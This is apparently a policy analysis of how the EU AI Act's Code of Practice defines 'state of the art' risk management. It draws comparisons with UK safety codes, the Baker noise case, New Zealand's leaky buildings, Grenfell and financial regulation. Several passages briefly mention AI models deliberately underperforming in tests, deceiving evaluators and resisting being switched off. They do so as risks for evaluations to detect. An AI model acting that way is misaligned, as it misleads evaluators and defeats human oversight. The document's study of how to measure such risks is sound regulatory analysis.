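The definition of best practice would do little for new research by itself. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the safety measures it reviewed. A rule that required only accepted practice would mostly have matched what these companies already reported doing. "State of the art" must mean something more demanding than best practice, because the glossary includes both terms.

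The Code applies this higher level only to some tasks. It calls for at least state-of-the-art model evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm) and risk estimation, and for state-of-the-art techniques when developers test whether their safeguards hold. The safeguards themselves, such as filtering training data or teaching a model to refuse, need only be "appropriate", and the glossary allows a developer to meet that standard through best practice.

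On paper, new evaluations are adopted more readily than new safeguards under the Code. China's standard has the opposite effect. A recital in the Code (an introductory clause that guides interpretation) narrows the Code's gap by adding that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

As an exception, the same recital lets a developer use a less advanced method if that method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. If a model cannot answer basic questions about growing bacteria, even with good elicitation, there is little point in running a long trial of whether it helps novices make a biological weapon. The exception frees effort for cases where a better method would reveal more, but its effect depends heavily on how strictly the regulator reads "conclusively". A model that fails a simple test may be hiding an ability, or the developer may have run the test badly.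 The measure on model evaluations does not contain this exception, so it isn't clear how far the recital loosens the measure.

The European Commission has also defined "state of the art" differently. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the Commission's request for technical standards on AI, which describes the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that is "accepted as good practice" and does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. This definition is much closer to the generally recognised rules of the Kalkar decision than to the Code's "forefront".

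Suppose one laboratory published a new method last month for detecting whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests, and a second has reproduced the result. Under the Code's definition, a regulator could reasonably expect developers to use the method, particularly since the Code calls for state-of-the-art techniques against this kind of deception. Under the definition in the standards request, however, a developer could reply that the method is still experimental.

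*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* treats the risks in its catalogue as part of the state of the art, but labels some of the measures against them "experimental". That seems sensible, although it could require developers to know about a danger without requiring them to try the newest way of reducing it.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, calls the phrase "state of the art" vague to the point of being circular. It is unclear whether standards have to follow the state of the art or determine it. If they determine it, a method becomes state of the art only when a standards committee includes it, and until then research outside the committee doesn't require anyone to do more. The paper also doubts that the phrase demands the highest level of precaution that current technology allows.

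### Who may declare a method state of the art

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to decide which methods qualify, what to do when experts disagree, or when to raise expectations as new evidence appears. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues point out this gap and propose a way to fill it in their April 2026 memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. The memo comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy.

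Eder and colleagues argue that developers' own practice can't decide which methods are good enough. The Code already defines best practice by what developers accept, so anything "beyond" it needs approval from a different source. They propose scientific discussion that includes academics, civil society and independent experts as well as companies. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the memo, adds that anyone can advance the state of the art with sound evidence, such as results that other researchers have reviewed or reproduced.

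The memo proposes three criteria for a method:

- **Availability.** Developers must be able to use it now. If publishing the details would be dangerous or would make the method less effective, partial disclosure may be enough.
- **Proportionality.** It should offer the best balance of effectiveness and burden, with more demanding measures justified where the risk is high or uncertain.
- **Verifiability.** Outsiders must be able to check the claims made for it, through clear documentation and, for experiments, reproducible results.

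As with the tugs' radios, the duty covers only methods that are available. This excludes a promising idea that nobody has yet turned into a working tool. It may also exclude a method that one company keeps to itself, which would leave the rest of the industry with a lower duty until the company shares enough for others to use it.

Proportionality is the hardest of the three to apply. Suppose one evaluation costs £1m and finds 60% of the flaws planted in a model, a second costs £2m and finds 80%, and a third costs £3m and finds 70%. The third is a bad choice because the second costs less and finds more flaws. Choosing between the first two also requires a judgement about how much extra safety is worth, which *g* represents in the British formula.

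EU law doesn't set a number either. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that an EU measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced, and that regulators have some discretion when judging this requires a complex assessment of evidence. It also stresses that how much evaluation effort the law can justify is still an open question. A developer that objects to an expensive evaluation and a regulator that demands it can both appeal to proportionality.

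Verifiability is probably the most useful criterion for keeping out weak methods, but verification can be slow. Peer review can take months, and by the time it ends, the developer may have released a stronger model on which the method no longer works. Reproducing a result may also require access that only the developer can give.

Eder and colleagues want the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, to make the decision. The Office would monitor gaps in current methods and receive evidence from anyone who thinks they have filled one. It would then assess the method, with help from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts where necessary, and announce any change. A public register would list the current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. This would help researchers, who currently have no obvious place to submit a method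 for a ruling.

In May 2026 the register was still a recommendation. The Future Society says a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code could tell developers which methods count, but it wants a register that would inform everyone else as well. For now, the developer decides first. The Code requires it to keep a justification for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, and to show that justification to the AI Office on request. If the Office doesn't ask, or lacks the expertise to challenge the justification, the developer's choice will usually stand.

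### When no good method exists

All these tests are ways of choosing among methods that someone has already developed. The Board could have shored up its roadway, and the tug owners could have bought radios. But for some of the risks in the Code, developers may have no adequate method to choose.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) studied how well popular benchmarks cover the risks in the Code. They reviewed which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used in their public documents, selected five of these, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult expert questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects.

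An AI model sorted every question by which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies it tested. To check the sorting, experts labelled 597 questions by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of three candidate models, agreed well with the experts. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. Prandi and colleagues then grouped the capabilities and tendencies under the Code's four main risks.

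| Main risk in the Code | Questions on any related trait | Share of all questions | Questions on a central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

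The benchmarks also had no questions on self-replication or on automating AI research. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact.

Even the better-covered rows look weaker when the questions are examined. The figure for manipulation is high because Prandi and colleagues included questions about hallucination and social bias, which make up about 94% of it. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human intent. These mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer them all correctly and still resist being switched off. Some questions may also be counted more than once in the totals, because a question can test several traits.

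The low numbers are less certain than they look. The whole collection has only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so a sample of 597 would most likely contain none. The check against experts therefore shows little about how well the AI model detects such questions. Prandi and colleagues also used 13 capabilities, while the final Code has 14.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. The six benchmarks exclude tests from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, although the study's survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used them. A count of benchmark questions also leaves out red-teaming and trials with human volunteers. Prandi and colleagues' conclusion that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own is well supported, but their claim that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities goes further than their data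 allow. A developer that gave the AI Office only its scores on these six benchmarks would be providing almost no evidence about three of the four main risks.

A state-of-the-art duty can push that developer towards better methods where they exist. The Code lists several, including red-teaming, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw in order to study it. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes many parts of the process on which experts have yet to agree. It identifies who is best placed to work on each, but does not propose solutions.

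In an immature field, "at least state of the art" can be a low standard, because a developer that uses the best available method has met this part of its duty even if that method is poor. The Code, for example, requires state-of-the-art risk estimation but accepts an estimate that consists of a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

The Code requires developers to account for that uncertainty by adding a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their assessments, and they may release a model only if they determine that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator must also account for the extra uncertainty. A better evaluation could justify a smaller margin, which gives companies a reason to pay for research into one. But the incentive is fairly weak, because the developer also proposes the margin and the criteria for acceptable risk. A company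 with no reliable test for loss of control can fund research into one or explain to the AI Office why its existing margin is wide enough.

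## Accepted methods under open duties: UK workplace safety and building codes

A firm under an open duty has to predict which methods an inspector or judge will accept. A government can make this easier by publishing a method that it will accept from any firm, while leaving other methods lawful. This is called a deemed-to-comply pathway. UK workplace safety law has used it since 1974, and the building codes of New Zealand and Australia since the 1990s. These systems have run long enough to show what happens when researchers find that a published method isn't good enough.

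### The Robens report's complaint about detailed rules

In 1970, nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations governed safety in British workplaces. Each year, around 1,000 people died at work and half a million were injured. The government asked a committee led by Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the system, and it reported in 1972.

*Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) describes the committee's view that there was too much law and that it was the wrong kind. Regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to adoption, and one took fifteen. The committee called updating them all "an endless and increasingly hopeless task". Only one in six accidents reported under the Factories Act involved a broken regulation. The committee blamed the law's focus on physical things such as machine guards and lighting, which left out training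 and how firms organised work.

The one-in-six figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes accidents that the rules prevented. The delay is harder to dismiss, because if a regulation takes five years to adopt, the method it requires may already be five years old when the regulation takes effect.

The Robens committee's main conclusion was that regulation by outside agencies could improve safety only so far, and that industry had to regulate itself better. Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, quotes this conclusion in a letter to an Australian parliamentary committee. Robens also wanted officials to consider a voluntary code or standard before making any new regulation.

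The Trades Union Congress had opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, and it asked for more inspectors and higher fines. Ashton cites the historian Chris Sirrs, who found that the committee quickly dismissed both requests and was strongly influenced by its sponsoring department. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin later called the committee's view of rules and enforcement "distorted", according to HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022).

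Deaths at work have since fallen to around a tenth of their early-1970s level, according to HSM, but the fall doesn't show whether open duties work better than detailed rules. Whole industries, some of them dangerous, disappeared over the same period. A government-commissioned review, *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011), found few studies robust enough to measure what regulation had contributed. It also cited an estimate of 8,000 cancer deaths a year from past exposure at work, which the figures for fatal accidents leave out.

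### What a firm must prove if it departs from a code

Parliament adopted most of the committee's scheme in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act places general duties on employers, most of them limited to what is reasonably practicable. Section 16 allows the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, to approve codes of practice that give practical guidance on meeting those duties. Approving a code requires a minister's consent but no change to the law.

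Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, failing to follow one of these codes is not an offence in itself, but the prosecution can use the code as evidence in a criminal trial. If it proves that the firm did not follow a relevant provision, the court treats the matter covered by that provision as proved against the firm, unless the firm satisfies the court that it met the duty in another way.

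Suppose a code recommends a fixed metal guard around a cutting machine, but a factory instead uses a light beam that stops the blade when a hand crosses it. If HSE prosecutes, it only has to show that the guard was missing. To prove it did not break the law, the factory must then show, for example with test results and maintenance records, that its beam protected workers well enough to meet the legal duty.

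This is more generous to new methods than the equivalence clause in China's earlier standard, which required a provider using its own method to record "does not conform" in its report. A British factory can switch to the beam without asking permission, but it may not find out whether its evidence is good enough until an inspector objects or someone gets hurt. A cautious manager who could choose either device therefore has a good reason to buy the guard.

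### Why firms want the codes

By 2011 there were 53 approved codes alongside about 200 sets of regulations. Löfstedt received more than 250 responses to his call for evidence. Those who commented on "reasonably practicable" overwhelmingly wanted to keep the phrase, but many people were confused about what it required. Because small firms rarely employ a safety specialist, they found it especially hard to apply and risked taking too few precautions or too many.

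A wide range of respondents saw the codes as a vital link between the general duties and daily practice. A small firm can get concrete guidance from a code, while a larger firm with its own experts remains free to meet the duty another way. HSE can also update a code more easily than Parliament can change a regulation. Even so, Löfstedt found some codes out of date and others too long and technical, and he recommended that HSE review all of them.

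He also found firms treating advice as law. Many businesses had their kettles and microwaves tested every year, although the electrical safety regulations did not require this. HSE had reissued its guidance to correct the mistake, but some respondents thought the guidance had caused it. Fear of being sued also encouraged unnecessary testing, because test certificates are useful in court.

A specific threshold can also direct attention away from where people get hurt. Until 2005, construction rules required particular equipment for work at a height of two metres or more. The regulations that replaced them cover any height from which a fall could injure someone. In 2010/11, falls from below two metres caused 2,949 major injuries across all industries, compared with 475 from above two metres. A rule that starts at two metres can therefore miss much of the harm, though these figures don't show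 that low falls are more dangerous, since people probably spend far more time at low heights. An evaluation found that many employers changed their practices after the threshold was removed, but that very few managers understood the new requirements.

### Baker v Quantum Clothing: when research overtakes a code

The UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011) concerns how long an official code can protect employers after research has shown harm below its limit. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years she was exposed to an average of about 85 decibels over each working day, which slightly damaged her hearing. Six other workers brought claims against her employer and three other companies, and the courts treated all seven claims as test cases.

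The government had published a noise code in 1972 that set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day. The code predated the 1974 Act, so section 17 did not apply to it, and Mrs Baker's claim was civil, not criminal. But the employers relied on the code much as a firm would rely on an approved code today.

Every increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so a worker at the limit received 2^(5/3), or about 3.2, times as much energy as Mrs Baker. Noise at her level was still harmful to some people. The code included a warning that its limits would not remove all risk, because some people's hearing is more easily damaged.

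Researchers had measured the risk of hearing loss from workplace noise. The code was based on a 1970 study by William Burns and Douglas Robinson, who advised that the limit should not exceed 90 decibels but otherwise left the choice to whoever decided what risk was acceptable. The National Physical Laboratory published risk tables in 1973, and an international standard followed in 1975. A British standard of July 1976 gave a method for estimating how many workers would lose hearing at a given exposure.

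The tights maker Pretty Polly had these figures in its own files. A December 1982 memo there used the international standard to estimate the risk of hearing damage. After 20 years, 16% of workers would be affected at 90 decibels and 6% at 85. After 40 years, the figures were 21% and 10%. The risk fell to zero only at 80 decibels.

Hardly anyone used the research. An engineer who had advised employers since the 1970s told the trial judge that he had never seen the Laboratory's tables used in industry. His clients asked him how to comply with the code, and he agreed that this was a different question from how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers. Government inspectors also concentrated on workplaces above 90 decibels, where the danger was greatest. In 1975, an inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly and made no recommendations.

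### Three answers on when the duty changed

The judges disagreed about when employers should have started protecting workers exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels.

| Judges | Average employer, in negligence | Better-informed employer, in negligence | Duty under the Factories Act 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, restored by the Supreme Court majority | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 | Same dates as in negligence |
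| Court of Appeal | January 1988 | Late 1983 | January 1978 |
| The two dissenting Supreme Court judges | Late 1970s | Late 1970s | 1978 |

The Court of Appeal derived its date of 1978 directly from research. It held that whether a workplace is safe does not depend on what people think at the time, so the official view of acceptable risk was irrelevant to the Factories Act duty. Once ordinary employers could use the 1976 standard to estimate the risk, they had to act on the result. The court allowed some months for the assessment and another six to nine months to provide ear protectors.

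The UK Supreme Court rejected this by three votes to two. The majority held that safety is relative and that courts must judge it by the knowledge and standards of the time. The code had set those standards, and they changed only when employers generally learned, through a government consultation that ran until mid-1988, that a European directive would require ear protection to be available from 85 decibels. The trial judge allowed employers about two more years to act, until 1 January 1990, when the new regulations began. An average employer could therefore lawfully ignore the 1976 standard for more than thirteen years.

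Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, had a serious argument for waiting, because the risk tables contained no natural cut-off. For people aged 60 who had worked in noise for 40 years, the additional risk was about 6% at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84. If any measurable risk triggered a duty, employers would have had to act even below 85 decibels, although inspectors and experts accepted 90, in line with the official advice. Researchers could estimate the harm at each level, but someone still had to decide how much was acceptable.

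The dissenting judges thought this case was easy enough, because employers should have known by 1976 that noise below 90 decibels would harm some workers, and ear protectors were not very expensive. That seems the stronger view of the facts, since the code itself had warned employers of the danger. But the majority's approach is the law, and it gives a published standard a lot of power to delay the effect of new research.

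Lord Mance also disagreed with the Court of Appeal's view that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is substantially out of proportion to the risk. He called this an unjustified addition to the wording of the Act. He didn't need the point to decide the case, but his reading would bring *g*, the multiplier in the cost formula for reasonable practicability, closer to 1.

### What happened to employers who knew more

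Courtaulds, a textile group that owned one of the four companies, set up a noise committee and surveyed its factories. In 1983 its lawyers and medical officer strongly recommended hearing protection for workers exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. It had also lobbied against an early European proposal for an 85-decibel limit, arguing that protection would cost too much but not claiming that the noise was harmless. The trial judge took this as evidence that Courtaulds understood the risk by early 1983. He reached the same conclusion about Pretty Polly, partly because of its memo, and gave both companies until the start of 1985 to act.

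Guy Warwick was a much smaller clothing company. There was no evidence that anyone there knew about the 1972 code, and it had never surveyed its noise levels. The later date of 1990 applied to it.

The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive for companies with safety departments to be worse off than companies that "wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance would have removed the difference. He argued that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had discovered no new facts, only formed a stricter view of published ones, so the law was penalising them for starting to do more than everyone else. Lord Dyson disagreed because he thought a company that had concluded the limit was no longer acceptable could not go on relying on it. That left Lord Mance without a majority on this point, so the earlier date for the two companies stood.

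He also listed cases in which a code would not protect even an average employer. Heavy lobbying might have weakened its standards, or everyone in the industry might have grown apathetic about the danger. The code might also have fallen behind technology and scientific understanding. An employer that knows, or ought to know, that a code is out of date can't rely on it.

The words "ought to know" matter most for research uptake. An older ruling that the Supreme Court applied requires employers to keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge and not be too slow to use it. But another ruling warns judges against blaming an employer for not taking a step that other employers had not taken either. In *Baker*, the court also gave more weight to the official limit than to a British standard that anyone could buy.

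An AI developer might be under a similar duty, with an official code that names a set of biology questions as the test for dangerous knowledge. Researchers might then publish a harder evaluation. If the developer runs it and finds that its model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer loses the code's protection and must act within a reasonable time. If it never runs the evaluation, it can argue that it met the accepted standard. A developer that runs the evaluation and adds good safeguards is in no legal danger, but it has paid for both. The ruling therefore gives companies that want to spend as little as possible a reason not to run the evaluation.

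That incentive not to look is weaker for the largest AI developers. Their researchers read, and often write, the relevant papers, so these companies resemble Courtaulds far more than Guy Warwick. A court could use their publications and their comments on draft laws as evidence of what they knew. The incentive would be stronger for a smaller company that adapts someone else's model and has no safety team. A regulator could weaken it by requiring developers to review new evaluations regularly, because skipping a review would breach a separate duty.

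### Three routes through a building code

Regulators face the same choice with building codes, before construction starts. New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building bylaws with a performance-based code under the Building Act 1991, and Australia published a performance-based code in 1996. Each code sets performance requirements, which describe what a building must do. New Zealand's clause on external moisture, for example, requires roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, but it doesn't specify a material or construction method.

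An applicant can show compliance by one of three main routes.

| Route | Name in New Zealand | Name in Australia | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a published design | Acceptable Solution | Deemed-to-Satisfy Provisions | The drawings match the published details |
| Pass a published test or calculation | Verification Method | Verification Method, one way of supporting a Performance Solution | The result meets the published criterion |
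| Propose something else | Alternative Solution | Performance Solution, formerly Alternative Solution | The design meets the performance requirement itself or, in Australia, is at least equivalent to the published provisions |

On the first route, a New Zealand official must accept a design that follows the Acceptable Solution, even if the official doubts it will work. This gives builders certainty, but any fault in the published solution will be repeated in new houses built to it.

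On the third route, the applicant needs evidence such as laboratory tests, calculations, an expert's opinion or a record of the method working elsewhere. New Zealand officials must have reasonable grounds to believe the building will comply. Since 2021, Australian applicants have also had to agree a design brief with the people affected by the decision. The brief sets out the assessment method and the result that will count as success, which makes it harder to choose a test afterwards that favours the proposal.

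The applicant gets a decision before building anything, unlike the British factory with its light beam. But the decision normally covers only that building, so the next applicant with the same idea may have to prove it again. Both countries reduce this problem through CodeMark, which certifies building products. Officials must accept a certified product for the uses its certificate covers, so the manufacturer can spread the cost of the evidence over every sale.

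The Australian option of showing equivalence is often easier than proving directly that a design meets the performance requirement, because the applicant can compare two designs under the same test. But the new design then only has to be as good as the one in the published provision, so if that provision is too weak, an equivalent design will be too weak as well.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

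During the 1990s, New Zealand builders put up many houses with flat, plaster-like outer walls, small eaves and complicated roofs. Water got in around windows and joints and could not drain or dry out, so the timber frames rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Its range for the number of homes was wide, from 22,000 to 89,000, because rot hidden inside walls was hard to count.

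The open route contributed to the failure because officials approved wall systems without good evidence that they would stay watertight once ordinary builders had installed them. The 1991 Act had also let private certifiers compete with councils to check plans and buildings, which gave the certifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. In 2002, an official inquiry led by Don Hunn, a former head of the public service, found failures throughout the industry and its supervision.

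But houses built to the published solutions could also rot. In 1998 the building authority accepted a standard that allowed untreated, kiln-dried pine in the frames of outside walls, on the reasoning that the wall would keep the timber dry. When the wall leaked, the frame had no protection against decay. In the same year, a public inquiry in British Columbia reported on leaking apartment buildings in and around Vancouver, so the danger was known abroad when New Zealand weakened its safeguard.

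In a 2003 article on the affair, the political scientist Peter May put most of the blame on weak accountability. He argued that a performance-based system gives firms more freedom and so needs stronger checks on how they use it, which New Zealand had failed to provide. This explains the poor approvals well but the untreated timber less well. The published solution itself mistakenly allowed untreated pine, so a builder using the pine could have passed even a strict inspection.

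New Zealand introduced a new Building Act in 2004, with tighter control of the bodies that approve buildings. It also brought back treated timber and rewrote the Acceptable Solution for outside walls. Under the new version, each wall design is scored for risk, and higher-risk designs must have a drained cavity behind the cladding so that water that gets past the surface can escape. Research on moisture in walls reached ordinary builders mainly through this more detailed accepted method, and only after thousands of houses had failed.

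### Grenfell Tower and guidance read as law

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

The law in England set an open duty that external walls adequately resist the spread of fire, given the building's height, use and position. The public inquiry concluded in 2019 that Grenfell Tower's walls had not met this requirement. Officials had also published guidance on how to comply, Approved Document B. In court, following the guidance counts in a firm's favour and departing from it counts against the firm, but neither decides the case.

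The inquiry's Phase 2 report, published in 2024, found that people throughout the construction industry had treated the guidance as a complete statement of the law. For the outer surface of tall buildings, the guidance accepted a British fire rating called Class 0. Laboratories awarded this rating based on small tests of how a material's surface behaved in a fire. Those tests could not show what would happen when a whole wall of panels caught fire and the plastic inside them melted and burned. A designer who checked only that a panel was Class 0 could therefore fail to consider whether the wall met the legal requirement.

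In 2001, the government commissioned a large-scale test in which panels with the same type of core burned violently. Officials did not publish the results, and the Class 0 rating stayed in Approved Document B until March 2025, more than 23 years after the test. The delay seems worse than the one in *Baker*, where the research was public and an employer could have looked it up.

The outdated rating was one of several causes. The inquiry also found systematic dishonesty by companies that made and sold the panels and insulation, and serious failures by the people who designed and approved the refurbishment. A better test in the guidance would have helped less if manufacturers had still misled customers about their test results. Even so, a busy designer could have relied on Class 0 in good faith.

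The inquiry recommended that the guidance carry clear warnings that following it does not guarantee compliance with the law. This would correct the legal misunderstanding, but designers would probably still rely on the guidance, since they use it to avoid working out each answer from first principles. The government had already replaced part of the open duty with a fixed rule in 2018, when it banned most combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres.

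### How timber became an accepted method

Australian timber construction shows the pathway working as intended. Until 2016, the published fire provisions generally limited timber apartment buildings to about three storeys. A developer who wanted to build higher had to propose an alternative solution and support it with fire engineering, which uses calculations and tests to predict how a fire will develop and how the structure will respond.

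In 2012 the developer Lend Lease completed Forté, a ten-storey apartment building in Melbourne, by this route. Its structure is largely cross-laminated timber, made by gluing layers of wood at right angles into thick panels. If the rule had required concrete or steel, the developer would have needed a change in the law before building.

The 2016 edition of the national code then added a published solution for timber apartments, hotels and offices up to 25 metres high, or about eight storeys. It requires sprinklers, fire-resistant linings over the timber and barriers inside cavities. A builder who follows these details no longer has to commission a separate case for using timber. Later editions extended the solution to other types of building.

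Project teams had little reason to do this work, because it would mainly help their competitors. Forest and Wood Products Australia, the timber industry's research body, prepared much of the case for the change. It could justify the expense because a new accepted method would increase demand for the whole industry's timber.

The published solution allows only some of what engineers can now do. It relies heavily on covering the timber, so an architect who wants to leave large areas of wood exposed generally still needs a Performance Solution. Most builders will probably choose covered timber, which costs less to approve, unless their clients value exposed timber enough to justify the extra evidence.

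## Why open duties fill up with named methods

British ministers and Australian building officials deliberately published accepted methods for meeting open duties. Named methods also appear when no law calls for them, because firms want to know in advance what will count as compliance, and both officials and consultants benefit from telling them.

### How a principle becomes a checklist

The clearest account of this process comes from financial regulation. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, examined how the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, tried to rely less on detailed rules and more on broad principles. One principle required firms to treat their customers fairly and left them to work out how.

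Principles let the FSA deal with conduct that nobody had foreseen. Five Citigroup traders in London used a computer program to sell €12.9bn of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8bn at lower prices. No rule forbade this, but the FSA fined the bank £4m and took its £9.96m profit because it had breached principles on diligence and risk management.

The case showed other banks that a firm could follow every detailed rule and still be fined. Black calls the danger of reading a principle differently from the regulator "interpretive risk". Firms try to reduce it by asking for specifics, and the FSA supplied many in speeches, policy papers and case studies of good and bad practice. Compliance staff and lawyers searched each speech for hints of a change.

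Consultancies then sold firms ready-made systems for showing that they treated customers fairly. A relatively small group of consultants served many firms, so Black expected the firms to end up with similar ones. Officials also form habits. The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, set no minimum share of a new company that the public had to be able to buy, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%.

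The table presents the drift as a sequence, but Black, who identifies most of these pressures, doesn't put them in a fixed order. Some of the gains listed are inferences from her account.

| Step | Who gains | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| A law or regulator sets an uncertain duty | Legislators and the regulator | They avoid settling a technical argument and can act against harms nobody foresaw |
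| Firms ask what the regulator will accept | Large firms with lawyers and contacts | They get an early answer and can propose their own practice |
| The regulator issues guidance | Officials and small firms | Officials can decide cases consistently, and small firms get a method they couldn't have designed |
| Auditors, lawyers and consultants write checklists | Advisers and managers | Advisers can sell one product many times, and managers get a record to show if something goes wrong |
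| Departing from the checklist becomes risky | Firms that already use the method, and its suppliers | Rivals with a different method have to pay to prove that it works |

A researcher with a better method gains little from the last three steps unless officials or advisers put that method in the guidance.

Black calls the result the compliance paradox. A principle gives firms freedom, but uncertainty makes them act cautiously and alike. This is one of seven paradoxes she describes. Another is that firms stop taking a principle seriously if the regulator never punishes breaches, but demand detailed rules to protect themselves if it punishes every breach. The last is that supporters hope principles will build trust between firms and their regulator, but principles work only where some trust already exists.

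Her evidence for the consultants' influence is fairly thin. She relies partly on advertisements and anecdotes, and notes that nobody had yet studied in detail how firms were carrying out the FSA's fairness programme. She also points to an older parallel, a model of internal controls from the early 1990s called COSO. She cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who says consultants adapted and spread COSO until it became the defining method of risk management in companies and public bodies.

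Black also doesn't think drafters can prevent the problem by choosing the right kind of rule. She cites a comparison of UK accounting requirements with the US ones that applied to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The two countries had almost identical principles and rules, and differed mainly in how people applied them.

### From one sentence in Article 55 to an appendix

Article 55 of the EU AI Act combined an open duty with a named method from the start. It requires developers to use state-of-the-art evaluations, and it also specifically requires adversarial testing. A developer that found a better way to discover dangerous behaviour would therefore still have to run adversarial tests on its own model and document the results.

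The rest of the duty was open, and companies wanted to know what it meant before it took effect. The EU normally leaves such details to its standards bodies, but they can take years. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), the code of practice was meant to fill the gap. The AI Office had independent experts draft it in eleven months, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants.

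The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Firms, researchers and campaigners could propose what the Commission should accept. Large developers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

The drafts also lost some detail. Early versions used key performance indicators (KPIs), which are checkable measures of whether a company has done what it promised. Oliver and colleagues removed the KPIs from the third draft, in March 2025, and told readers not to expect them in the final text. They strengthened the reporting duties instead.

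Their drafting principles suggest a reason. The drafters wanted measures specific enough for a developer to know how to meet them, but without unnecessary proxy metrics, which companies can satisfy without becoming safer. If the indicator were the number of red-teaming hours, for example, a developer would score better for a slow search than for a clever one. Without indicators, a developer can justify a new method in its report, but officials have to read and judge the argument, which takes more skill than checking a number.

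Oliver and colleagues also wrote that if a developer achieves equal or better safety in a less burdensome way, its approach should count as improving the state of the art. The final Code keeps a similar recital about more efficient alternatives. The recital helps a company with a cheaper test, but it doesn't mention tests that find more dangers and cost more.

The final Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, has ten commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. Much of the technical detail is in an appendix on model evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix's elicitation requirements. Developers must minimise the chance that a test misses an ability or that the model deceives the testers. Their elicitation must also match the skills of people who might misuse the model and the way they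 expect customers to use it.

Those are results, but the appendix adds examples of how to achieve them, such as giving the model more computing power while it answers, connecting it to software tools, training it further or improving the prompts. A method that isn't on the list can still satisfy the requirement, so this part of the Code is much more open than a fixed bank of questions.

### How others turned the Code into a form

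The testing non-profit METR released a template for a safety framework under the Code. METR (2025) had already made a version for the Code's third draft, and last updated the template on 13 August, 34 days after the Code's publication. The template is free for anyone to copy and has sections on topics such as risk analysis, evaluation teams and the choice of suitable evaluations, with sample wording and blanks for the company to fill in.

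A company without policy staff could use METR's template to produce a respectable framework in days. METR warns that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, but a busy company may still treat the sample wording as the safest choice. Black's consultants sold their models, so a free one could spread even faster.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, uses the Code to compare eight companies, including Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It lists the appendix's elicitation requirements beside what each company has reported, such as changes to the computing power a model may use during tests. This puts useful pressure on companies that report nothing. But a company might also choose a technique from the Code's examples over a better one that readers of the comparison wouldn't recognise.

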